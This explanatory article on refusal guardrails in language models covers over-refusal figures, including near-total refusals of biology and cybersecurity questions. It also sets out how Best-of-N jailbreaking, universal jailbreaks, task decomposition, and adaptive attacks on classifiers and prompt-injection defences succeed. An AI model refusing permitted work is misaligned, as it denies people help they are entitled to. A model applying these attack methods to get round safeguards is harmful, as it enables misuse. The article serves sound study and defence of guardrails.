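# Refusal guardrails in language models: why refusing most harmful requests falls short of refusing all

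## What refusal guardrails are and what they are asked to do

Language models are computer programs that produce text in reply to text. People use them as chatbots, coding assistants and agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The general knowledge that lets a model explain how a vaccine works also includes information that could get people killed, so the companies that offer these models write policies on what their models should not help with and build mechanisms to enforce them. A *refusal* is a response in which a model declines to give the requested help. A *guardrail* is any mechanism meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, whether developers train it into the model or place it around the model as separate software.

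Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives test results across 16 policy areas, including illegal substances, disordered eating and targeted violence. The heaviest guardrails protect against biological and chemical weapons and against cyberattacks, where the models have become very capable. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's GPT-6 Astra model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

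Many of the requests that guardrails must sort are "dual use", meaning that the same help serves both attackers and defenders. In a 2026 description of its cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups. Ransomware is prohibited outright, breaking into a system to test its defences is high-risk dual use, scanning publicly accessible systems is low-risk dual use, and fixing known bugs is benign. A hired security tester and a criminal may type the same words, and the text of a request seldom proves who sent it or what they are authorised to do. One response is to vary the guardrails by customer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single model that the company offers to everyone as Fable, with strong safeguards, and to approved organisations as Mythos.

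### Why the same prompt can get two different answers

A model writes its answer one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with the new token added to the text. Suppose that, after a harmful request, the first word of an apology has probability 0.97 and the first word of a helpful answer has probability 0.03. About three in every hundred responses to that same request will then begin as helpful answers.

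A setting called the *temperature* controls how random the choice of each token is. The software divides each token's score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities, so lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the highest-scoring token. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token. A *random seed*, the number that starts off the random draws, determines which sample comes out.

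In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested how random sampling affects refusals. He gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, running each request 20 times per model, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label over the 20 runs. One request for harmful instructions drew three refusals, nine partial answers and eight full answers. A prompt's *elicitation probability* is the chance that the model gives a harmful answer to it when sampling at random. For this request it was about 40%, counting only full answers and averaging over the temperatures.

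The headline range should be discounted somewhat, because part of it comes from models switching between refusals and partial answers. The average across models was 24.9% with three labels, but fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable group, while none of the 15 self-harm requests crossed his threshold for instability. All four models are also small by current standards, so the figures may not apply to large commercial ones. But the mechanism applies to any model that samples its answers, so one refusal doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse the same request again.

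### One harmful request, layer by layer

When a user asks a commercial chatbot how to make a nerve agent, an *input classifier* checks the request first in a typical deployment. A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller model, that labels a prompt or an answer as harmful or harmless. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, explains that input monitoring looks for attempts at misuse and output monitoring catches unsafe answers before the user sees them. The input classifier can use only the user's prompt and the conversation so far. It can stop the request before the model writes anything, or divert it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the second option, in which an older, less capable model answers the flagged query.

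If a request gets past the filter, it reaches the model, which developers have trained to refuse harmful requests. The model works from the whole conversation and has more options than a filter. It can refuse, answer only the safe part of a question, or direct a person in distress to a helpline.

If the model starts to comply, an *output classifier* checks the answer as it is generated and can cut it short. This catches dangerous replies to innocent-looking prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a version that works on the model's *activations*, the numbers inside the network as it computes its answer. When the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. Real systems don't always separate input and output checks this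 neatly. For cybersecurity, for example, Anthropic screens all of Fable 5.1's traffic with a probe on the activations and passes whatever the probe flags to a second, more thorough classifier.

In the last layer, automated systems and human reviewers examine an account's record over many conversations. This review is slower and comes too late to take back an answer, but it can find patterns that aren't visible in any single message. That matters because, as OpenAI notes, a user can combine individually permissible steps from different sessions and accounts into something harmful. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarizes individual interactions and then searches the summaries for signs of misuse. The company may warn the user or, in severe cases, close the account. OpenAI can also move a suspicious account to a setting where the model refuses more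 kinds of requests.

Many published test results cover only one of these layers. Both companies run their standard refusal tests on the model without the classifiers that surround it in production, so a poor score can overstate what a real user could get.

### Two kinds of error, and who decides

A guardrail can fail by letting a harmful request through (a *miss*) or by refusing or blocking a harmless one (*over-refusal*). In its guidance for developers, Google warns that safety classifiers will make both mistakes and that developers have to find a balance between them.

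The simplest way to miss fewer harmful requests is to block more requests near the line, including harmless ones. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a "safety margin", and made it wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. At launch, the company reported that the safeguards came into play in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average is a poor guide to how often a biologist with ordinary questions would be refused, because refusals are spread unevenly. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter *The Batch*, reported that the testing firm Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions, and that evaluators running a test of long computer tasks said the model refused about 35% of them.

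Outside testing of GPT-6 Astra shows the same tradeoff. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested the model with safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of benign requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. In OpenAI's own test of the model without those safeguards, 99.8% of responses to the most severe biological requests were safe. The two tests use different requests and different standards. SecureBio counts how often the system refuses, and notes that the answers that are not refusals can differ a good deal in how risky they are.

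Every such number depends on a *judge*, the person or model that decides whether an answer was harmful. The judge is now usually another language model, which also makes mistakes. When Larsen had two models judge the same 35,005 responses, they agreed on 89.1% of them. One judge also labeled identical answers differently for 9 of the 154 prompts to which a model had given the same answer five times.

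Some answers flagged as harmful reflect a disagreement about policy more than an error by the model. In one test of Fable 5.1, the model declined to name a dose for injecting a drug, then explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades strictly on purpose and flags many answers of this kind, even ones that discourage drug use. Under that grading, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of single harmful requests when testers reached it directly, as software developers do, and to 99.53% on the company's consumer site, where standing instructions from Anthropic precede every conversation. It refused none of the harmless requests when reached directly and 0.34% of them on the consumer site.

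### Attackers, and the trouble with averages

Those tests mostly use direct requests, but someone determined to get an answer will try other approaches. A *jailbreak* is a prompting method that gets a model to give help its guardrails are meant to block, and a *universal jailbreak* is a single method that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Universality matters because a harmful project usually raises many questions, and finding a new jailbreak for each takes far more work. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public challenge in which 339 people tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a guarded model. Four of them obtained all eight answers, but Anthropic accepted only one of the four methods as clearly universal.

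The challenge was a case of *red-teaming*, which means testing a system by having people or programs try to make it fail. The most demanding red-teaming uses *adaptive attacks*, which the attacker designs or adjusts against the particular defence. Testers usually report the outcome as an *attack success rate*, which can mean either the share of attempts that obtain harmful help or the share of target requests for which some attempt eventually does. An attacker who gets answers to all eight target questions, but needs 100 tries for each, has a success rate of 1% by attempts and 100% by requests. When Anthropic ran 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86% of the attempts succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% with them.

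Suppose a guardrail refuses 999 of 1,000 harmful test prompts. Its average reliability is 99.9%, and if people picked prompts from the list at random, one in a thousand would get through. But an attacker can search for the one prompt that works, then reuse it, adapt it to other questions or share it. He can also try prompts outside the list, which is a tiny sample of everything a person could type. *Worst-case reliability* is how well a guardrail does on the inputs that are hardest for it. A high average on typical inputs doesn't guarantee any minimum level of worst-case reliability.

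GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse against jailbreak prompts than on ordinary harmful requests. In OpenAI's ordinary refusal test, the bare model responded safely to 94.3% of severe biological requests. It resisted only 10.3% of jailbreak prompts on severe biological topics, which attacking programs had written to beat OpenAI's earlier models. Astra scored 99.8% and 98.2% on the same two tests, a large improvement that the comparison somewhat overstates because the prompts were built to defeat its predecessors. OpenAI therefore also lets attacking programs adjust their approach over several turns of conversation, and counts the model as successful only if all of a given number of attacks fail. This score still covers only the attackers OpenAI thought to use, but it is much closer to what a persistent adversary would face.

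Getting past a model's refusals doesn't always take much ingenuity. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) argues that overall refusal rates hide how well refusals hold up under slight rewording, so a model can look robust on single prompts even when its refusals are fragile. Continuing the task after a refusal can also be enough. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of models that use software tools over long tasks, counted how often a model that had first refused a dangerous request gave unsafe help later in the same task. This happened after 8% of initial refusals for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60% for Mistral Large 3.

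Anthropic writes that it does not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust, and OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model built on deep learning, the technique behind all of these systems. The first question, then, is how reliable a guardrail has to be. That depends on how many tries attackers get and how much harm one miss can do. OpenAI, for instance, worries less about a single biological answer slipping past one layer, because it thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored help. The second question is how anyone could know that a guardrail is reliable enough, when the prompts that matter most may be ones no tester has tried. The third is how developers can make it that reliable without refusing the biologists and security engineers who ask similar questions for good reasons.

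## Why a small failure rate can still be unsafe

An attacker who fails can usually try again. Let p be the chance that a single attempt gets harmful help, so that the attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The attacker's chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

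1 − (1 − p)^n

A guardrail that stops 99.9% of attempts fails with probability p = 0.001 on each one. Someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, because 0.999^1000 is about 0.37. About 3,000 attempts raise the chance to 95%. When p is small, reaching 95% takes about 3/p attempts, so a guardrail that fails a tenth as often requires ten times as many attempts. That is a serious obstacle for someone typing by hand but a much smaller one for a program. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how testers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, responded to a refusal by sending thousands of automated prompts. The system eventually gave them instructions for making a lethal mixture.

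If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, a billion attempts across all of a service's users produce about 1,000 successes. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out that a developer may test a model on thousands of queries before release, while the released model may process billions every day. A jailbreak that never works in testing may still work after a million attempts.

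The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and they may not be. If a classifier always gives the same verdict on the same text, 1,000 identical attempts are no more likely to succeed than one, so the formula overstates the attacker's chances. It understates those chances if the attacker learns from each refusal, because later attempts are then better than earlier ones.

### Failures per request, per attempt and per attacker

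A developer can state a guardrail's failure rate in three ways, and the figures can differ by a factor of thousands. The rate per ordinary request is the share of all everyday requests that end in harmful help. The rate per hostile attempt is the share of deliberate attacks that succeed. The rate per determined attacker is the share of persistent people who eventually get harmful help, however many tries it takes.

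A hypothetical service handles a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are jailbreak attempts. Its guardrail misses 1% of those attempts and makes no other errors, so it fails ten times a day. That is one failure per 100,000 requests overall, but one per 100 jailbreak attempts. The overall rate is low mainly because most users aren't attacking, and it would fall by about half if the number of harmless users doubled. An attacker who makes 300 independent attempts would still have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

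OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) tests representative prompts, challenging prompts and jailbreaks separately, which distinguishes ordinary use from attack. Measuring failures per determined attacker requires a different test, in which skilled people work on a system until they succeed or run out of time. When the AI Security Institute did this with GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, reported a 100% success rate across the systems tested, though the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. The failure rate per determined attacker had not improved, but the extra time was a large improvement in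 practice because far fewer people will put in seven hours of expert work than ten minutes.

More recent results vary more between models. The research organisation FAR.AI estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI's testers found none for less than an estimated $14,000 in Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the cost varied more than a hundredfold across the four models tested. The $14,000 is a statistical lower limit for the attacks FAR.AI ran, so a better attack could cost less.

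A higher failure rate on single harmful requests doesn't always mean that a system is easier to misuse. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to such requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. But the company has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, the version with stronger safeguards.

A reader can't safely treat a model's average failure rate as the chance that each attempt will succeed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% is an average over many prompts, some of which may work nearly every time and others never. The formula gives an attacker a 95% chance of success within 34 attempts only if each attempt has the same 8.5% chance.

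Applying the formula to an average success rate can produce a large error. Suppose each attempt at an attack has a 2% chance of succeeding on half of the harmful requests in a test and no chance on the other half. The average success rate is 1%, so the formula predicts that 500 attempts per request will succeed at least once on 99% of the requests, but they would actually succeed on only half.

### What 10,000 attempts achieved

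The way to avoid this error is to try each request many times and record how many requests have drawn a harmful answer after each number of attempts. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) did this in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* with 159 requests from HarmBench, a public test set. Their program made small random changes to a request's appearance, leaving it readable, and sent it to the model. It repeated this with new random changes until another model graded an answer as harmful or the program had made 10,000 attempts. The researchers then checked the flagged answers by hand. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained relevant information, even if incomplete.

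When asked once in plain wording, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful help on 0.6% of the requests (one of 159). With 100 altered attempts per request, that share rose to 41%. With 10,000, it reached 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 89% for GPT-4o and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had given no harmful help when asked once. The attack needed no access to the model's internals. A run of up to 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o cost $9 and got harmful help on half of the requests. Similar attacks worked with images and speech.

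All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence of how today's models would do, but the way the attack worked is still instructive. When the researchers sent successful text prompts again, they got harmful answers only about 30% of the time on average. The attack had found prompts that were more likely to elicit a harmful answer, but its success also depended on chance in the sampling. It still worked at temperature zero, which removes most of that chance, because the random changes to the prompt supplied plenty of variation. Its success rate on text fell by between 0.7 and 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

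Success rose with the number of attempts N in a regular way, roughly following a *power law*:

−log(attack success rate) = a × N^(−b)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model. Every tenfold increase in attempts shrinks the left-hand side by the same factor. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the left-hand side roughly halves each time, so the success rate rises from 41% at 100 attempts to about 64% at 1,000 and 80% at 10,000. This is close to the 78% that the researchers measured. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts on text predicted the result at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were too low for the models with the highest final success rates.

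The power law is odd because the formula at the start of this section predicts a much faster change. For any one request, the chance that the attacker is still failing shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this on the same jailbreaking data and found that each request did follow the exponential. The power law appears when the requests are averaged, because a small number have such low success probabilities that they take thousands of attempts, which slows the rise in the average. The researchers proved that the curve has exponent b if the density of requests with single-attempt success probability p behaves like p^(b−1) near zero and, under mild conditions, only if it does. Llama 3 8B had no such hard requests. The attack succeeded on all of them within its budget, and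 the success rate rose faster than a power law.

So an average curve may flatten because the attacker has run out of easy requests, rather than because the guardrail has become reliable.

### Predicting many attempts from few

Testing every request 10,000 times takes a lot of computation, so much of the later work tries to predict the result from a smaller test. One method estimates p separately for each request from, say, 100 attempts and applies the formula, but if the model refuses a request all 100 times, the estimate is zero and the method predicts that the model will always refuse it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) showed two problems with another method, fitting a straight line to the curve on logarithmic axes. The points on the curve come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and the pattern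 at low numbers of attempts may not be the one that dominates at higher numbers. The paper's own method fits a single probability distribution to the success rates of all requests together and uses more of the test attempts on the hardest requests.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* to predict success rates at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per request. Across three attacks on two models, the average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the request-by-request method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse as attempts increase, so testing each attack once can misidentify the more dangerous one. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text succeeded less often on the first attempt than prompts from a model trained to attack, but overtook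 them by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of the requests and the trained attacker on 75%.

Longer extrapolations are less reliable. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, ran up to 10,000 attempts per request on small open models and found no fixed power law. The exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000. Power laws fitted to the first 100 attempts and extended to 10,000 misestimated the share of requests for which every attempt had failed by factors of roughly 1.4 to 20, depending on the model and the judge. Because the exponent rises, extrapolating from early attempts will tend to underestimate the attacker's success.

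Researchers also disagree about the far end of the curve. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that a strong attack on a weaker model makes the attacker's remaining failures fall exponentially. Their explanation is that under such an attack, even the safest request keeps some minimum chance of a harmful answer. Biroli thinks the exponential is more likely an effect of the test set's size, because any finite list has a hardest request, and once that is the only one left, the average curve has to follow its exponential. His own data fit this well, but they come from models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and from fallible judges. When people checked a sample, they agreed with only 14% of one judge's harmful labels on one model.

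These methods all assume a fixed attack with independent attempts, but real attackers can change their approach, which changes p. When Hughes and colleagues combined their random changes with a second known technique, the number of attempts needed to break 74% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from about 6,000 to 274. A forecast made for the first attack would have been little use for predicting how well the combination worked.

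### When an attacker needs many answers

How much a single failure to refuse matters depends on the attacker's goal. One answer may be enough if it is working malicious code, which the attacker can copy and reuse. Making a weapon usually takes a series of correct answers, which seems to give the defender a great advantage. For example, if a project needs eight answers and the guardrail blocks each with a probability of 90%, the attacker's chance of getting all eight is 0.1^8, or one in a hundred million, assuming that the failures are independent and he gets one try per question.

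Most of that protection disappears once he can retry. With 50 tries at each question, he has a more than 99% chance of getting any given answer and a 96% chance of getting all eight. He still needs to recognise a correct answer, which is hard for a novice.

A universal jailbreak removes the protection even without many tries per question. If the same technique works on all eight questions, the failures are *correlated*, so an attacker who gets one answer can very likely get the others. If one attacker in ten finds such a technique, about one in ten gets all eight answers, which is ten million times as many as if the failures were independent. This is why Davies treats universal jailbreaks separately from one-off bad answers.

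A second guardrail also adds less protection if it tends to miss the same attacks as the first. If two guardrails each miss one attack in a hundred, the pair will miss one in ten thousand only if their failures are independent. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by the number of attempts needed to get them past each model, then compared the rankings between models. The rank correlations were typically 0.6 to 0.8 (1 would mean an identical order), so requests that easily got past one company's model tended to get past another's easily too. One model with a different kind of defence had lower correlations with the rest, of 0.3 to 0.5.

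### Harmful goals made of harmless requests

Every successful attack discussed so far has involved a harmful request that the guardrail should have stopped. But an attacker can sometimes divide a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless, and a model that refuses every openly harmful request will still answer these.

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) combined a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that mostly doesn't. The strong model did the difficult but innocent part of a task, and the weak model did the easy but harmful part. In one experiment, the models had to write working software with a deliberate security flaw, across 300 combinations of program and flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B succeeded together 43% of the time. Alone, Opus never succeeded, and Llama succeeded about 3% of the time,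 even when it split the task into the same two steps. The gain was smaller with Mistral 7B as the weak model, which succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with help from Opus.

GPT-4 judged the results and another model wrote the tasks, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but the gap between 3% and 43% is too large for that to explain. Opus did nothing that a refusal test would count as a failure. For four of the five weak models, the combination worked best with the most capable of the three Claude models, so improving a model's useful abilities can increase this kind of misuse even if its refusals don't get worse.

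Later work has moved towards tasks where the attacker needs the strong model's knowledge. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes an attacker who doesn't know the answer to a harmful question and pieces it together by asking a series of innocent ones. The attacker doesn't need a jailbreak because no single question has anything to disguise. The method helped attackers more with biology questions than with cybersecurity questions, where the gain was modest.

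*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) applies the idea to agents, using 253 harmful tasks split into an average of six pieces each. Three classifiers, shown each piece without the rest of the task, labelled about 97% of the pieces benign. The researchers had built the pieces to look benign, so the figure mostly confirms that they did this well and doesn't show how often a real attacker would succeed. An attacker also needs some understanding of a task to divide it, and if all the pieces are in a textbook, the model may not be adding much.

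A guardrail can judge the pieces of a split-up harmful request together, but it then needs a rule for when a series is suspicious enough to flag. Flagging the first piece will also stop many people with an ordinary reason to ask, while by the last piece the attacker already has what he needs. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) therefore scores monitors on whether they flag a harmful series within a certain window, and gives no credit for flags that come too early.

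### What keeps the number of attempts down

Providers of commercial models limit how fast a user can send requests and can close suspicious accounts, so attackers don't get unlimited attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, and each failed attempt carries a 1% risk that the provider closes the account. The attacker will last about 100 attempts on average and have about a 9% chance of succeeding before the ban. With unlimited attempts, success would be practically certain. Against this attacker, a modest detection system protects as well as a large improvement in refusals would.

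He may be able to open another account, though. Each new one gives him another 9% chance, and 32 accounts bring his overall chance back to 95%. A ban therefore helps mainly to the extent that accounts are hard to replace, unless the provider can recognise him when he opens a new one.

Some published attacks were easier to carry out than they would be for an outsider. OpenAI writes that it gave the AI Security Institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, internal policy guidance and access to the reasoning of its monitoring models, and that it switched off some enforcement during testing. This help makes sense for finding flaws, but an outsider without it would probably need longer than the testers did.

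Many attackers will also give up early, but it is unclear how much this reduces the risk. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran automated attacks using 7,826 harmful requests. The strongest attack succeeded on 6.1% of them against Fable 5 and 11.5% against Opus 4.8. One step-by-step attack succeeded on 477 requests against Fable 5, 247 of them at the first step, and by the third step further attempts added much less. An attacker who stops after a few tries has therefore already had a good part of the chance of success that a more persistent attacker would have.

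The Best-of-N results give a rough estimate of what a hard limit on attempts would achieve. On the Claude and GPT models, 53% to 71% of the eventual successes came within the first 100 attempts, so a limit of 100 per request would have prevented fewer than half of the successes. On the Gemini models, it would have prevented 70% to 78%. But these attackers were programs with a fixed maximum number of attempts. People get bored or frightened, and those who give up after five refusals are probably less likely to act on an answer than those who keep trying for a week.

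Account limits are least effective against an attacker who splits a harmful task into harmless requests, because he may never trigger a refusal that would draw attention to him. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) studies an attacker who also spreads these requests over accounts that the provider cannot connect. No single answer completes the task, and a classifier that checks one request at a time should allow each of them. A defence that uses each account's history can check only the fragments sent from that account.

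## How attackers find the prompts that fail

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 100,000^50, or 10^250, different prompts of exactly 50 tokens. A developer who tested a trillion of them would cover about 10^−238 of the total. Many real prompts are far longer than 50 tokens.

A large number of possible prompts doesn't necessarily make a guardrail safe. If one prompt in a thousand gets past it, a tester who draws prompts at random will probably hit one within a few thousand draws, whether there are a million possible prompts or 10^250. If such prompts are too rare to find at random, an attacker may still be able to find them with a directed search.

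Searching for a prompt that gets past a guardrail is like trying to open a combination lock with 50 dials and 100,000 positions on each, which has as many settings as there are prompts. If the lock gives no sign until every dial is right, nobody will ever open it by guessing. If each dial clicks at its correct position, a thief can set the dials one at a time and needs at most 5 million tries. Guardrails are somewhere in between, because a partial answer can show an attacker that he is getting closer, though less clearly than a click would.

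*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that one well-known automated attack uses 256,000 queries, in 500 steps of 512, to find a string of 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible strings of that length. The attack needs access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models don't have, but it shows that a search may need to try only a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

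### Searching instead of sampling

An attacker who searches for a prompt that fails uses the result of each attempt to choose the next one, while a tester who samples prompts picks each one regardless of earlier results. Cisco compared single-message attacks with attacks that continued over several turns on 15 closed models. The success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4. Feedback may not explain the whole increase, since a longer conversation also gives the attacker more chances. Three Amazon models, however, resisted the longer attacks better than the single messages.

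Attackers also bring knowledge from earlier attempts on other systems. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's cost estimates. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. These combine into more than 100 million variants, from which they drew 1,000 at random. An experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. They counted a variant as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains, such as biology or cybersecurity.

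| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Universal jailbreaks made up 6.3% of the random variants and 77% of the expert's variants on Grok 4.5. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, they made up 1.8% and 46%. The expert had not tuned his variants to any particular model, so his advantage came from general experience. The combinations of model and domain that were weakest against random variants were also weakest against his, so he didn't uncover a different kind of weakness.

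The random draws alone covered at most 0.001% of the variants and still found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an estimated cost of $58 each, so the size of the space did not protect that model. The zeros for Fable 5 and Sol are good evidence that those models resist fixed attacks. But Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which they describe as particularly effective against the most robust models, though more expensive.

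A working jailbreak's value to an attacker depends on how good the model's answers are. In earlier research, complicated jailbreaks often made those answers worse. In the Anthropic paper *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that this loss shrinks as models improve, so a successful jailbreak of a stronger model gives the attacker more useful answers. Across 28 jailbreaks and five capability tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model, lost 7.7% when it had the most time to reason.

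Some attackers try wordings by hand and build on whatever gets a promising response. Others use optimisation programs, which vary a prompt automatically and keep the changes that improve a numerical score. Attackers can also have a language model write the prompts and use the target's replies to improve them.

### What random errors reveal about nearby ones

Image recognition researchers encountered the difference between random testing and search years before chatbots were common. They found that changing an image so slightly that a person would hardly notice could make a classifier mislabel it. Such an image is called an *adversarial example*. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) asked in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* whether these errors were surprising, given how often the same classifiers mislabel images with random noise added.

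Their argument is geometric. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in 3,072-dimensional space. Adding random noise moves the point in a random direction. With so many dimensions, nearly all the noisy copies are about the same distance from the original, near the surface of a sphere around it.

In the simplest case, a flat boundary separates the images that the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong. The error rate in noise is then the share of the sphere's surface that lies beyond the boundary. In a high-dimensional sphere, most of the surface lies very close to the equator, so a boundary that cuts off even 1% of it has to pass near the centre, where the original image is. The distance from the original to the nearest error is

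d = −σ × Φ^(−1)(μ)

Here σ is the strength of the noise on each number, μ is the error rate, and Φ^(−1) turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. Almost all of the movement from random noise is in directions that don't lead toward the boundary, while an attacker can move directly toward it.

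Reducing the error rate helps surprisingly little. If the classifier's error rate in random noise falls 10,000-fold, to one in a million, the formula gives a distance of about 0.48 to the nearest error, which is only about twice as far as before.

Real neural networks don't have flat boundaries, but when Ford and colleagues searched for the nearest errors of several image classifiers, they found them at roughly the distances the formula predicts. They also used a theorem that holds for a boundary of any shape. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within distance d of an error. This doesn't guarantee an error near the original image. One classifier of handwritten digits, trained to resist attacks, withstood small changes better but did no better in noise.

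In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) studied an artificial image task in which they knew the correct boundary exactly. Ordinary test errors tended to be near that boundary, on images that people also find hard, while adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere and many were obvious mistakes. When the researchers restricted attacks to the kinds of images the task normally produces, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared. A test set of normal images would therefore have missed most of the errors an attacker could find.

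None of this transfers directly to text. Tokens can't be changed by small amounts the way numbers can, and changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request. A related theorem, McDiarmid's inequality, covers strings whose tokens are drawn independently at random. It implies that if one in every thousand 50-token strings causes an error, a string is on average at most about 13 token changes away from one that does. But 13 changes can rewrite about a quarter of the prompt, and the words of a real sentence aren't independent.

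If random variation can get past a guardrail, as it did in the Best-of-N experiments, a directed search will probably do better. But searching text is harder than searching images. Nasr and colleagues write that small changes in wording have large and unpredictable effects on a model, which makes the methods that work well on images unreliable for text. Experiments are needed to measure how much protection this gives.

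### Attacks built for the defence

A defence that blocks every known jailbreak may have learned only to recognise those jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of search they thought most likely to work, gave it plenty of computing power, and checked the successes by hand. The attacks succeeded in more than 90% of test cases against most of the defences.

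Only two of the 12 defences were designed mainly to stop jailbreaks. The others protect against *prompt injection*, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email, to make the model act against its user. One of the two jailbreak defences adds optimised text to the prompt. Against it, an attacking model that learned from its results got harmful help on 98% of the requests tested. The other, Circuit Breakers, trains the model itself to resist attacks, but the same kind of attacker succeeded on 100% of requests.

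The prompt injection results show that testing on a fixed list of attacks can greatly understate how often a defence fails. A model trained to resist injected instructions failed in 2% of cases on a standard set of attacks, but in 96% when the researchers searched for attacks against it. For two defences that rearrange or mark the text in the prompt, the failure rate rose from as low as 1% to more than 95%.

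Separate classifiers did only slightly better. The search beat three of them in more than 90% of cases and a fourth in 71%. In these tests the attacker could see each classifier's verdict and confidence score, which a commercial provider might hide. But attackers can do well with less information. Against one of the other defences, which relies on a check the attacker isn't supposed to know about, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without any knowledge of the check, and in 95% once the attacker knew how the defence worked.

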